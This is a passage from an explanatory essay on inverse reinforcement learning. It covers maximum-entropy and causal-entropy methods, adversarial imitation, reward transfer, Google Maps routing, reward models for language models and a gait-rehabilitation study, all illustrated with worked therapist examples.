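4. Add a small multiple of the gap μ_E − μ(π) to w, and return to step 2 until the gap is negligible.

If patients gain more function in the record than under the current policy, the weight on function rises and the next policy favours it more. The search can't get stuck at a false solution, because the quantity it minimises (the largest value of Λ for each w) is convex in w. Each gap only adjusts the weights, so the accumulated weights remain when the gap reaches zero, whereas in the projection method the gap was itself the weight vector.

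### A therapist who varies the exercise

A second therapist has only Gentle, Moderate and Intense available and varies the choice from session to session.

| Exercise | Function gained | Discomfort | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0 | 0.212 |
| Moderate | 3 | 1 | 0.576 |
| Intense | 4 | 3 | 0.212 |

Average function is 0.212 × 1 + 0.576 × 3 + 0.212 × 4 = 2.788, and average discomfort is 0.576 × 1 + 0.212 × 3 = 1.212. Today's exercise has no effect on tomorrow's menu, so the future adds the same amount to every Q and cancels out of any comparison. Under the soft-optimal model, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities (the log-odds) then equals the difference in reward. Comparing Moderate and then Intense with Gentle gives:

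log(0.576 / 0.212) = 1 = 2w₁ + w₂

log(0.212 / 0.212) = 0 = 3w₁ + 3w₂

The comparison with Intense requires w₂ = −w₁, and substituting this into the comparison with Moderate gives w₁ = 1. The fitted reward is function gained minus discomfort, so c = 1.

The iterative procedure reaches the same answer. Starting from weights of zero, it predicts each exercise a third of the time, which gives averages of 2.667 for function and 1.333 for discomfort. The observed averages differ from these by 0.121 and −0.121, so the update raises the function weight and lowers the discomfort weight by the same amount. Later updates continue in that direction until the weights reach (1, −1).

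The two matching conditions and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determine all three probabilities, so maximizing entropy had no effect on them. With a fourth exercise, there is one more unknown than there are equations, and maximizing entropy selects one of the possible solutions. If the same therapist could also use Hard and still followed the weights (1, −1), the soft-optimal probabilities would be 0.083 for Gentle, 0.225 for Moderate, 0.083 for Intense and 0.610 for Hard. The feature averages would be 4.138 and 1.693. Given only those two averages, maximum entropy would recover both weights and all four probabilities.

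When a therapist always picks Moderate from three exercises, the log-odds of that choice are infinite, so no finite weights fit and the updates increase the weights forever. In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues assume that the fitted policy gives every action some probability, and note that allowing a small mismatch in the averages avoids the problem.

### The same weights from maximum likelihood

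A statistician could ignore entropy, assume from the start that the therapist is soft-optimal, and choose the weights that make the record most probable. In the one-state example, the average log-probability of a recorded choice is

w · (2.788, 1.212) − log Σₐ exp( w · φ(a) )

The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the observed average of that feature minus the model's predicted average. The slopes are all zero exactly when the averages match, so the maximum-likelihood weights are also (1, −1).

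Gleave and Toyer show that this also holds for longer sequences. Adding up the log-probabilities cancels most of the V terms and leaves w · μ_E minus the value of the starting state, plus a constant. The slope is μ_E − μ(π), the same gap as in step 4. The cancellation assumes that outcomes in the record occur as often as the dynamics imply, which is only approximately true of a small record. When γ is below 1, the slope equals this gap only if the likelihood also gives later actions less influence.

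Maximizing likelihood has the practical advantage that a neural network can replace the weighted sum of features as the reward function. The maximum-entropy argument then no longer justifies the result, but Gleave and Toyer say the approach still appears to work well.

### Taxi routes

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008) maximises entropy over whole paths instead of individual actions. On a road network, where a turn reliably leads to the intended street, this is equivalent to maximising causal entropy. Each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely.

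Maximum entropy differs from a model in which a driver at each junction compares only the best route available after each turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first road before separating. The junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because the shared road leads to two good routes and so has a value log 2 higher than the other road's. This is less convincing when two routes differ only by a short side street, since a driver may regard them as the same route.

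Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The researchers described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They then fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. They gave each model the start and end points of every trip.

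| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | n/a |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | n/a |
| Junction by junction, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Junction by junction, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy improved the single best guess by only about a percentage point. It did much more for the probabilities: a difference of 1.06 in average log-probability means that it gave a typical real route nearly three times as much probability as the junction-by-junction model did. (Rawat and Rust report the result as nearly 80 per cent of paths predicted correctly, but 78.8 per cent is the average share of distance. Only about half of the trips matched almost completely.)

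### When outcomes are random

Exercises have less predictable results than turns. To handle random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies each path's exponential by the probability of its chance events. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can fail badly when that assumption is false.

Suppose a therapist chooses between a safe exercise with a reward of 1 and a risky one. The risky exercise has a reward of 3 half the time and injures the patient the other half, for a reward of −100. The approximation scores the safe path at exp(1) = 2.7, the lucky path at ½ exp(3) = 10.0 and the injury at practically zero. This treats the lucky outcome as something the therapist can choose, with its reward reduced by log 2, about 0.69. The approximation therefore predicts that the therapist will choose the risky exercise 79 per cent of the time and almost never injure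 anyone. No policy could achieve this, because the lucky outcome can't happen in more than half of the sessions.

Under causal entropy, the therapist chooses an exercise before learning the outcome, so the risky exercise is worth its average, −48.5. The predicted probability of choosing it is practically zero.

Gleave and Toyer trace the error to the entropy of a whole path, which is the causal entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the state transitions. Maximising this total, rather than the causal entropy alone, favours actions with uncertain results, whether or not anyone wants the uncertainty.

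The 2010 paper compared causal entropy with the older approximation in a simulated game where three agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid and their moves sometimes failed. Causal entropy predicted the agents' next moves consistently better across six versions of the game. In another simulation, a mechanic chose tests and repairs by balancing the owner's cost, the mechanic's own profit and time. Causal entropy predicted these choices better than a model based on the frequencies of past actions, even with a tenth of the training data. In both cases the reported scores measure prediction, not whether the fitted weights matched those that generated the behaviour.

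The third test did use the weights. Ziebart and colleagues generated five imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. An earlier method performed poorly because it looked for a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) that made the demonstrations optimal, and none existed. The causal entropy method treated the imperfections as random variation. A controller that acted optimally for the fitted costs did at least as well as the demonstrations on the original cost function. Paul Christiano's objection that matching never outperforms the demonstrator therefore doesn't apply when a designer fits the weights to noisy behaviour and then removes the noise.

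### Matching every state and action

Another way to predict actions from averages is to match more of them, up to the extreme case where every state-action pair has its own feature. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Matching all of them forces the learner to copy the demonstrator's action probabilities, so entropy is no longer needed to choose between policies.

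Exact occupancy matching is impractical in large environments. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced it with a contest between two models. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner uses reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the equivalent objective:

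minimise over π: D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λ H(π)

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. λ sets how strongly the objective favours unpredictable policies. When λ = 0, the best policy exactly copies the demonstrator's, a result that matching a short list of features cannot guarantee.

Ho and Ermon also proved that IRL is the dual of occupancy matching, a result that *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates. The multiplier argument is the same as before, except that each state-action pair now has its own matching condition, and the multipliers on those conditions form a reward function.

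However, the classifier does not recover that reward. An ideal classifier gives each pair the probability ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π) of coming from the demonstrator. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, this probability is one half for every pair, so the score no longer favours any action. Osa and colleagues therefore say that the method does not fully qualify as IRL. Other researchers later redesigned the classifier to extract a reward that could transfer to new dynamics.

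Jain and colleagues object to training two models against each other because it can be unstable and often needs special adjustments. Their method, successor feature matching, needs no classifier, because the difference between the demonstrator's and the learner's feature expectations already gives the weights that best separate the two.

Jain and colleagues tested their method on simulated bodies such as a walker and a quadruped, where it beat the adversarial methods and two methods that had access to the demonstrator's actions. When they substituted a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, their method's performance dropped only a little, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse.

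The choice of features mattered more. Features trained to predict the next state worked best overall. Features from a random, untrained network did well on the quadruped but poorly on the walker and the cheetah. The method doesn't solve the exploration problem, since the learner still has to discover the right behaviour by practising.

These scores measure how much reward the learner earned, not how well it predicted the demonstrator's next action. Successor feature matching also doesn't produce weights that can be interpreted, because its weight vector is the gap between the demonstrator's and the learner's feature averages, which shrinks to zero as matching succeeds. For the therapist who varies, maximum causal entropy IRL would end with weights of (1, −1) and successor feature matching with (0, 0), even if both matched the averages perfectly.

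### When the weights describe preferences

Researchers who use maximum-entropy methods interpret the remaining weights in different ways. The 2008 taxi paper treats them as the drivers' "collective utility function" and converts them to seconds. The fitted weights include a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes with many short roads. Drivers may dislike such routes, or the penalty may reflect junction delays that the 22 features don't measure. The 2010 paper more cautiously interprets the utilities in its models as "potentials", quantities used to compute probabilities. Gleave and Toyer call the reward interpretation "(somewhat) justified", because the soft equations resemble the usual ones for an optimal policy.

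Economists reached the same equations without entropy. As Rawat and Rust explain, models of dynamic discrete choice assume that a person always picks the best option, but that part of each option's reward is visible only to the person and not to the analyst. This hidden part differs on each occasion and follows the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. The resulting choice probabilities are identical to the soft-optimal ones. In these models, the entropy bonus equals the average hidden reward that the person gains by choosing well. In the IRL literature, by contrast, entropy represents a direct preference for randomising, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would have one.

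What the clinic should do with the therapist who varies depends on how it interprets the variation. At weights of (1, −1), the therapist's choices earn an average of 2.788 − 1.212 = 1.576 per session, while always using Moderate earns 2. If the variation is error, the clinic should standardise on Moderate. But the therapist may be adapting to how tired each patient is. On the economists' reading, the hidden part of the reward adds 0.975 per session, so the therapist's choices are worth 2.551, while always using Moderate is still worth only 2. The record and the fitted weights are the same in both cases. The size of the weights is also meaningful only relative to the variation, because weights of (2, −2) with hidden rewards twice as large would produce the same choices.

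The weights are evidence about a person's trade-offs only if the behavioural model is roughly right, the features cover what mattered, and the menu and dynamics are the ones the person faced. Otherwise they may just be the numbers that make the averages match. Suppose Hard was on the menu all along, but the therapist had no training in it and never considered it. An analyst who assumes all four exercises were real options will get a very different fit to the same record than one who leaves Hard out.

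| | Observed | Fit without Hard | Fit with Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.376 |
| Moderate | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.248 |
| Intense | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Hard | 0 | not on menu | 0.164 |
| Weight on function | | 1 | −0.22 |
| Weight on discomfort | | −1 | 0.03 |

The fit that includes Hard matches both averages exactly, but its weights imply that the therapist dislikes function and slightly likes discomfort. Under the weights (1, −1), the therapist would choose Hard most often, and average function would be far above the observed 2.788. The fit can lower average function to that value only by giving function a negative weight.

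Comparing the predicted and observed probabilities reveals this mistake, because the model predicts Moderate in a quarter of sessions and the therapist uses it in more than half. Even if the probabilities matched, the weights could still be wrong. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always make the soft-optimal model reproduce the behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. In the one-state example, this reward differs from the fitted one only by a harmless constant. With several states, it also includes the value of the states each action leads to, and many other rewards fit equally well. It can then give wrong forecasts when the dynamics change.

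## The case for recovering the reward to predict and act in changed conditions

A therapist's habits suit the exercises, patients and equipment available. If the clinic buys a new machine, the habits may change at once, but the trade-off between function and discomfort behind them stays the same, so an analyst who knows the trade-off can predict the new habits. Ng and Russell made a similar argument when they introduced IRL, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts. Someone with the right reward doesn't need the details of the demonstrator's policy, because ordinary reinforcement learning can find a good policy for the new conditions.

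They also thought the reward was more compact than a policy. For the therapist, the reward consists of one number, c, and the features of each exercise. A policy has to include a choice for every menu, and ten exercises can form 1,013 menus of two or more.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the demonstrator's aims must stay the same. A therapist who sees patients do well on a painful new exercise, for example, may start to care less about discomfort. Second, the analyst must know what the new options do. Third, the inferred reward must be right about whatever the change makes relevant, which a good fit to past choices doesn't guarantee. Gleave and Toyer point out that two rewards can fit the same record and still imply different behaviour in states that the demonstrator never visited.

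### Forecasting the response to a new exercise

The therapist always picks Moderate from Gentle, Moderate and Intense. If this choice is optimal, Moderate is at least as good as Gentle, so 3 − c ≥ 1 and c is at most 2. Moderate is also at least as good as Intense, so 3 − c ≥ 4 − 3c and c is at least 0.5. c is therefore between 0.5 and 2, and recording more sessions with the same choice can't narrow that range.

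Now suppose the clinic offers a new exercise with function f and discomfort d, where d is more than Moderate's 1. The therapist should switch to it if f − cd > 3 − c, which rearranges to

(f − 3) / (d − 1) > c

The left side is the extra function per unit of extra discomfort, and c is the rate at which the therapist breaks even.

| New option | Function | Discomfort | Therapist switches if | Forecast |
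|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5 | 2 | c < 2 | Switch |
| Second new exercise | 3.4 | 2 | c < 0.4 | Stay with Moderate |
| Third new exercise | 4 | 2 | c < 1 | Unknown |
| Intense with the new painkiller | 4 | 1.5 | c < 2 | Switch |

At c = 2, the therapist is indifferent between Moderate and the two options with a forecast of "switch". A program that has learned to output Moderate would be right about the second new exercise, but only by luck, and wrong about Hard and the painkiller.

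The clinic that plans to sell the Moderate machine cannot predict which remaining machine the therapist would choose. Gentle is worth 1 and Intense is worth 4 − 3c, so the therapist would pick Intense if c is below 1 and Gentle if it is above 1.

So an analyst can make some forecasts with certainty while knowing c only roughly. Economists have found the same in more complicated models. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), among others, which proves that some forecasts are the same under every reward that fits the data. Other forecasts depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

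The clinic could settle both of its open questions by offering the therapist the third new exercise as a small experiment. If the therapist switches to it, c is below 1, and the therapist would also choose Intense after the sale. If the therapist stays with Moderate, c is above 1, and the forecast is that the therapist would choose Gentle after the sale.

The second therapist, who varies the exercise, leaves a more informative record, which gave c = 1 exactly under the soft-optimal model. With the painkiller, the rewards would be 1 for Gentle, 2 for Moderate and 2.5 for Intense, so the model predicts probabilities of 0.12, 0.33 and 0.55. After the sale of the machine, it predicts an even split between Gentle and Intense. These forecasts are more precise because the model assumes that the log-odds between two exercises equal the difference in their rewards. If the therapist varies the exercise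 for some other reason, the forecasts could be badly wrong.

### How economists forecast policies without precedent

Economists have argued over a similar choice for decades. Reduced-form models summarise how behaviour has varied with circumstances, while structural models estimate the preferences and beliefs behind it. Rawat and Rust liken reduced-form estimation to imitation learning and structural estimation to IRL. They trace the usual argument for structural models to Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that these models better predict the effects of a change in government policy, such as a tax. People form their habits under the existing rules, so a summary of those habits may stop being accurate once the rules change.

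Reduced-form models can still predict the effect of a change if similar changes have happened before. If the Moderate machine has broken down a few times, the clinic can look up what the therapist did on those days and doesn't need c. Their predictions become less reliable when the record contains no similar change.

The Danish tax on new cars posed this difficulty. *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) estimated a structural model from nearly 39 million observations of Danes buying, keeping and selling cars. It is an equilibrium model, so it covers the whole market and not just one household's decision. This matters because cheaper new cars also change what people will pay for used ones, which affects owners who never planned to buy new.

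In their simulations, Denmark could raise its total tax revenue by cutting the registration tax on new cars. If it also raised the fuel tax, aggregate welfare, revenue and car ownership would rise, while driving, carbon dioxide emissions and the average age of cars would fall. People would own more cars but drive less because the reform would make a car cheaper to own and each kilometre more expensive. An earlier version of the study, *Equilibrium Trade in Automobile Markets* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2019), used the model to simulate another unprecedented event, a merger of all sellers of new cars into a monopoly, and found large welfare losses.

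A claim about welfare needs preferences even when a forecast of behaviour does not. Sales figures from a trial of the new taxes would show how many cars people buy, but not whether they are better off. The same is true in the clinic. The therapist will switch to Hard for any c between 0.5 and 2, so the behaviour is easy to predict. The improvement, by the therapist's own reward, is (5 − 2c) − (3 − c) = 2 − c. This could be anything from 0 to 1.5 units of function per session, and a manager deciding whether Hard is worth its price needs to know which. (Economists usually assume that the reward behind a person's choices also measures the person's welfare, which is a further step.)

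The Danish model fits the data well, but the data come from the existing tax regime, so the fit does not test the model's forecasts. Field experiments provide a better test, because a researcher can estimate the model using only the control group, predict how the treatment group will behave, and compare the prediction with what happened. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in which structural models passed this kind of test.

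They also warn that a structural model with wrong assumptions can fail in the same way as a reduced-form model or a cloned policy. Their example is a self-driving car whose designers infer its reward from city driving. If the inferred reward mixes what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside.

### Rewards that contain the old dynamics

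An invented example shows how this mix-up happens. A hospital robot starts in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a charging room, where the robot gets a reward of 1 per step, and the right door leads to an empty storeroom, where it gets none. Once inside either room, the robot never leaves. With γ = 0.9, the charging room has a value of 10, the hallway has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the storeroom has a value of 0. The optimal policy is to go left.

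Another reward produces the same policy. It gives −9 for going through the right door and 0 for everything else, including time in the charging room. Going left still beats going right by 9, so an analyst who watches the robot can't tell the two rewards apart.

If the two rooms are swapped, the robot should go right under the true reward. Under the other reward, it still goes left and stays in the storeroom forever. That reward attaches a penalty of −9 to an action, but the penalty was calculated from the reward lost by ending up in the wrong room under the old floor plan.

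An analyst can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, without changing the optimal policy. This is called potential shaping. In the example, Φ is the value of each state. Going right adds 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, going left adds 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and each step in the charging room adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which cancels the true reward of 1. The shaping is harmless while s′ is the state that actually follows, but it becomes harmful when the analyst stores the shaped reward as a reward for the action and the action later leads to a different state.

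Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to avoid this. Like *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, it trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. But it builds on a different framework, proposed by Chelsea Finn and colleagues in 2016, which gives the classifier a special form that lets the analyst extract a reward. Fu and colleagues applied this form to single steps instead of whole histories and added a second equation:

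D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) )

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where π is the learner's current policy, and g and h are neural networks. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere, which requires exp f to equal π(a | s). The function f therefore ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities.

On its own, f would be no better than the penalty on the right-hand door, because it rewards each action for being what the demonstrator did under the old dynamics. The second equation splits f into two parts. The network h can represent the long-run value of each state, which depends on the dynamics, and g represents the rest. Because g takes only the state as input, it can't reward or penalize the choice of a door, so the robot in the hallway would have to learn that the charging room is good.

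Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of such links must connect every pair of states. Conversely, they proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state.

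In the first test, on small random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. After the dynamics changed, it led to optimal behaviour, while a version that let g depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

The second test was a maze in which the learner had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. The learner reliably reached the goal only with the state-only version. The other methods kept steering it along the old path, which was now blocked.

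In the third, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the recovered state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average. With the policy copied from the healthy ant, it did not move forward and scored −59. An ant trained on the true reward scored 316, so the recovered reward achieved only about 41 per cent of that score.

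When nothing changed between training and testing, recovering a reward brought no clear advantage. On four standard control tasks, the version with action-dependent rewards did about as well as *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, slightly better on two and slightly worse on the others. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state sometimes lowered performance considerably. On a simulated running "half-cheetah", the score fell from 1,840 to 892.

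The restriction also rules out many ordinary preferences. The therapist's problem has a single state, so a state-only reward is the same for every exercise. An analyst could get round this by adding the patient's soreness and progress to the state, but some costs belong to the action itself, such as the price of a purchase. Rawat and Rust note that this is usual in economics.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang describe a different solution in their study, which applied adversarial IRL to people reading serialised fiction. Readers can stop at any time, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. Fixing that value let them separate the pleasure of the current episode from the anticipation of later ones, and then simulate other pricing schemes. The method needs at least one action whose reward the analyst can treat as known. For the therapist, "no exercise today" might be that action, if skipping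 a session really carries no penalty.

### Watching demonstrators in more than one environment

An analyst can also collect more varied evidence instead of restricting the reward. In the hallway example, a second robot with the same aims, in a building with the rooms swapped, would go right, and the penalty on the right-hand door could not explain that choice.

Earlier theory gave a yes-or-no test for whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant, assuming the analyst knows both demonstrators' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this test can be misleading when the policies are estimated from a finite record of behaviour. They work with regularised IRL, a family of behavioural models that includes the soft-optimal one and in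 which the demonstrator benefits from randomising.

Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the demonstrator wants to be in the second state. In one environment, the actions don't affect what happens next, and in the other they have a tiny effect in only one of the states. The demonstrator therefore acts almost at random in both, and the opposite of the true reward fits this behavior nearly as well as the true reward does. The two environments still pass the yes-or-no test. In a third environment, an agent in the second state can choose whether to stay there, and a learner trained on the reversed reward tends to leave.

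Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the test with a matter of degree. For each environment, consider all the changes to the reward that would leave behaviour there unaffected. If these changes are almost the same in both environments, the second demonstrator adds little. They measure the difference as an angle θ and prove that the loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ/2) )

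Here ε̂ is how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal under the inferred reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The sin² term is 0.25 at an angle of 60 degrees and about 0.0027 at 6 degrees, so the guarantee is roughly 91 times weaker at the smaller angle.

With a single demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee transfer only to dynamics close to the original ones. This supports a modest version of the transfer argument, in which a reward learned at one clinic can be useful at a similar clinic. Even the guarantee for two demonstrators is weak in practice, because under the soft-optimal model its constants grow exponentially as γ approaches 1 and as the demonstrators become more consistent. These constants describe the worst case, and the true losses may be much smaller.

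They tested the theory on a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent north for one demonstrator and east for the other. They then tried the inferred reward in a south wind, and with no wind but the effects of the actions rearranged. Transfer improved as the training winds got stronger, because stronger winds made the two demonstrators' environments more different. The experiments used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator, more than most clinics could collect.

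### Google Maps

The Google Maps route model relies on a different kind of transfer, in which the destination changes from trip to trip but the dynamics stay the same, since a turn always leads to the same street. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) inferred a reward for travelling along each segment of the world's roads.

The reward is useful here because it is compact. A table of rewards needs one entry for each state and action. Storing policies would require a separate table for every destination, which takes 200 million times as much space when there are 200 million states. Barnes and colleagues can compute the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route whenever someone asks for directions.

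They tested the model on 10 million trips, from the same two weeks as the training trips but on different dates. Their baseline was the predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving, the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the route taken rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent worldwide, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The 24 per cent at the top of the published range is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in tests in nine cities. On a less strict measure, the overlap between the recommended and actual driving routes, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.72 worldwide.

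This is strong evidence that an inferred reward can be useful on a very large scale and can guide trips to destinations a driver has not visited before, but it is much weaker evidence that the reward describes what drivers want.

In the nine test cities, a reward based on general features such as road type and surface raised exact route matches for driving from 42.7 to 45.5 per cent. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustable number for every road segment raised them to 50.3 per cent. Most of the model's 360 million parameters are these segment numbers, which can correct for anything the features get wrong. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. That reward improved the directions by compensating for the map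 error, and it doesn't show that drivers especially like the segment. A number fitted to one segment also wouldn't help anyone predict how drivers would use a new road.

Many different rewards would also lead to the same routes. Suppose someone changed the rewards to subtract 5 points each time a driver entered the city centre and add 5 points each time the driver left. For any two addresses, the total for every route between them would change by the same amount, so Google Maps would recommend the same routes as before. But a person reading the rewards might conclude that drivers dislike the city centre.

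Google recorded the demonstrations while people were using its navigation, so some drivers may have taken a route because the app suggested it. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after they removed noisy trips, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's true preferences. They trained a separate model for each region and found that accuracy dropped when they used one region's model in another. They attribute this to local preferences, though local errors in the map data could have a similar effect.

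In Barnes and colleagues' best behavioural model, drivers weigh up all the possible routes for the first ten steps and then follow the best one. The model trained 70 per cent faster than the maximum-entropy method and was slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan in roughly this way, but the gain over the next-best method was only 0.4 per cent for driving, which is too small to be much evidence of how people plan.

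### Why language models learn from rewards as well as text

The developers of language models also began with imitation and then added rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP without a reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the dynamics append the token to the text. In this MDP, training a model to predict the next token of existing text is behavioural cloning. Developers then train the language model further with scores from a reward model, a second network that scores answers.

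Sun and van der Schaar give three reasons for the extra step of learning a reward. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, so comparisons take less effort to collect than demonstrations. A model that imitates worked solutions in mathematics often fails to generalise, while a model trained on rewards can develop ways of reasoning that nobody demonstrated. A reward model also remains useful after training, because it can score several candidate answers to a new question and filter out the weak ones.

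The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

exp r(A) / ( exp r(A) + exp r(B) )

This is the soft-optimal rule for a choice between two options. If people prefer A 73 per cent of the time, its reward is higher than the other option's by log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, as in maximum causal entropy IRL, but the data are judgements of finished answers instead of the demonstrator's sequence of actions.

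A separate reward model isn't always necessary. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model's own probabilities until they fit the comparisons, so the reward is only implicit. Sun and van der Schaar count both approaches as IRL. They report that the version with an explicit reward model can perform better after careful tuning, while the direct method is more stable.

The dynamics of text never change, so none of this tests whether a reward still works under new dynamics. The questions do change, and the reward has to score answers that no person has written or compared. In mathematics, the reward often comes from a rule that checks the final answer. The success of that training is a good argument for learning from rewards, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can infer them from behaviour.

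## Rewards inferred from therapists and patients in rehabilitation

Some researchers want the reward itself because it can help them understand the person they observed. Rehabilitation seems like a good setting for this. Therapists make many small decisions based on what they feel and see, and they can't easily put much of that skill into words. Patients also choose how to move within the limits of their injuries.

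A reward inferred from a therapist's actions describes what the therapist is pursuing for the patient, while one inferred from a patient's movements describes what those movements favour. Researchers can record both people in the same room, so the first thing to establish about a study is whose actions it treats as the demonstration. It also matters whether the study's conclusion depends on the reward being correct or only on the resulting behaviour being good, and whether anyone compared the reward with evidence other than the behaviour it was inferred from.

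### Two therapists and one patient

After a stroke, many people have weakness on one side of the body and an unstable knee. In one common form of therapy, the patient walks down a corridor while one therapist supports the patient's weight and another pushes on the weak leg to help it move correctly. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Modeling Therapist Assistance during Gait Rehabilitation* (Smith, 2021, Arizona State University) compares three ways of learning this help from recordings, with the aim of programming a motorised knee brace.

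The team recorded four patients, but technical problems left usable data from only one. Two therapists took turns helping this patient. Sensors measured the angles of the thigh and lower leg, the pressure under the foot and the force of the therapist's hands at 28 points. The therapists rated their own help on each stride, and Smith kept only the strides they called good, 70 from the first therapist and 32 from the second. Smith used about three quarters of these for training and the rest for testing.

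Two of the methods, ordinary linear regression and Gaussian process regression, predict the torque (turning force) at the knee directly from the position of the leg. Gaussian process regression fits a more flexible curve. The third method is the 2008 version of maximum-entropy IRL. Smith defined 500 states for it by dividing the hip angle and the lower-leg angle into ten ranges each, and the part of the stride when the foot is on the ground into five phases. The actions were 20 levels of torque, and the reward depended only on the state.

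| | Linear regression | Gaussian process | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in torque explained, therapist 1 | 65% | 80% | 41% |
| Variation in torque explained, therapist 2 | 74% | 37% | 26% |
| Mean squared error, therapist 1 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| Mean squared error, therapist 2 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 2.23 |
| Trends over the session in the right direction | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

IRL came last on every row. (The 37 per cent figure is probably a mistake. The second therapist's torque had a variance of 3.03, so an error of 0.65 means the Gaussian process explained about 79 per cent of it.) IRL also underestimated how hard the therapists pushed. For the first therapist, its average peak was 3.33 newton-metres instead of 4.2, but it placed the peak at almost exactly the right moment in the stride.

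The last row covers five characteristics of the help, such as its peak and duration, for each of the two therapists, so five out of ten is no better than chance. The first therapist pushed harder as the session went on and the second less hard, while IRL predicted a slight decrease for both.

Rounding torque to 20 levels reduces accuracy by itself, so poor predictions don't prove that the reward is wrong. IRL also produced a map of how much reward each leg position carries in each phase of the stride, which the regressions can't produce. When the foot lands, the reward varies little between positions. It varies most at mid-stance, the middle of the phase when the foot is on the ground, with a peak at a hip angle of 7 to 11 degrees and a lower-leg angle of 21 to 25 degrees. The peak then moves towards a larger hip angle and a smaller lower-leg angle as the patient gets ready to push off. Smith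 interprets the map to mean that assistance becomes more critical towards mid-stance.

That interpretation is doubtful. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to states that appear often in the recordings, and a leg passes through much the same positions on every stride, with or without help. The map may therefore reflect how this patient walks more than what the therapists wanted. The team had also recorded the patient walking with little or no help, but the thesis does not compare the two sets of recordings, which could have shown which positions the therapists were steering the leg towards.

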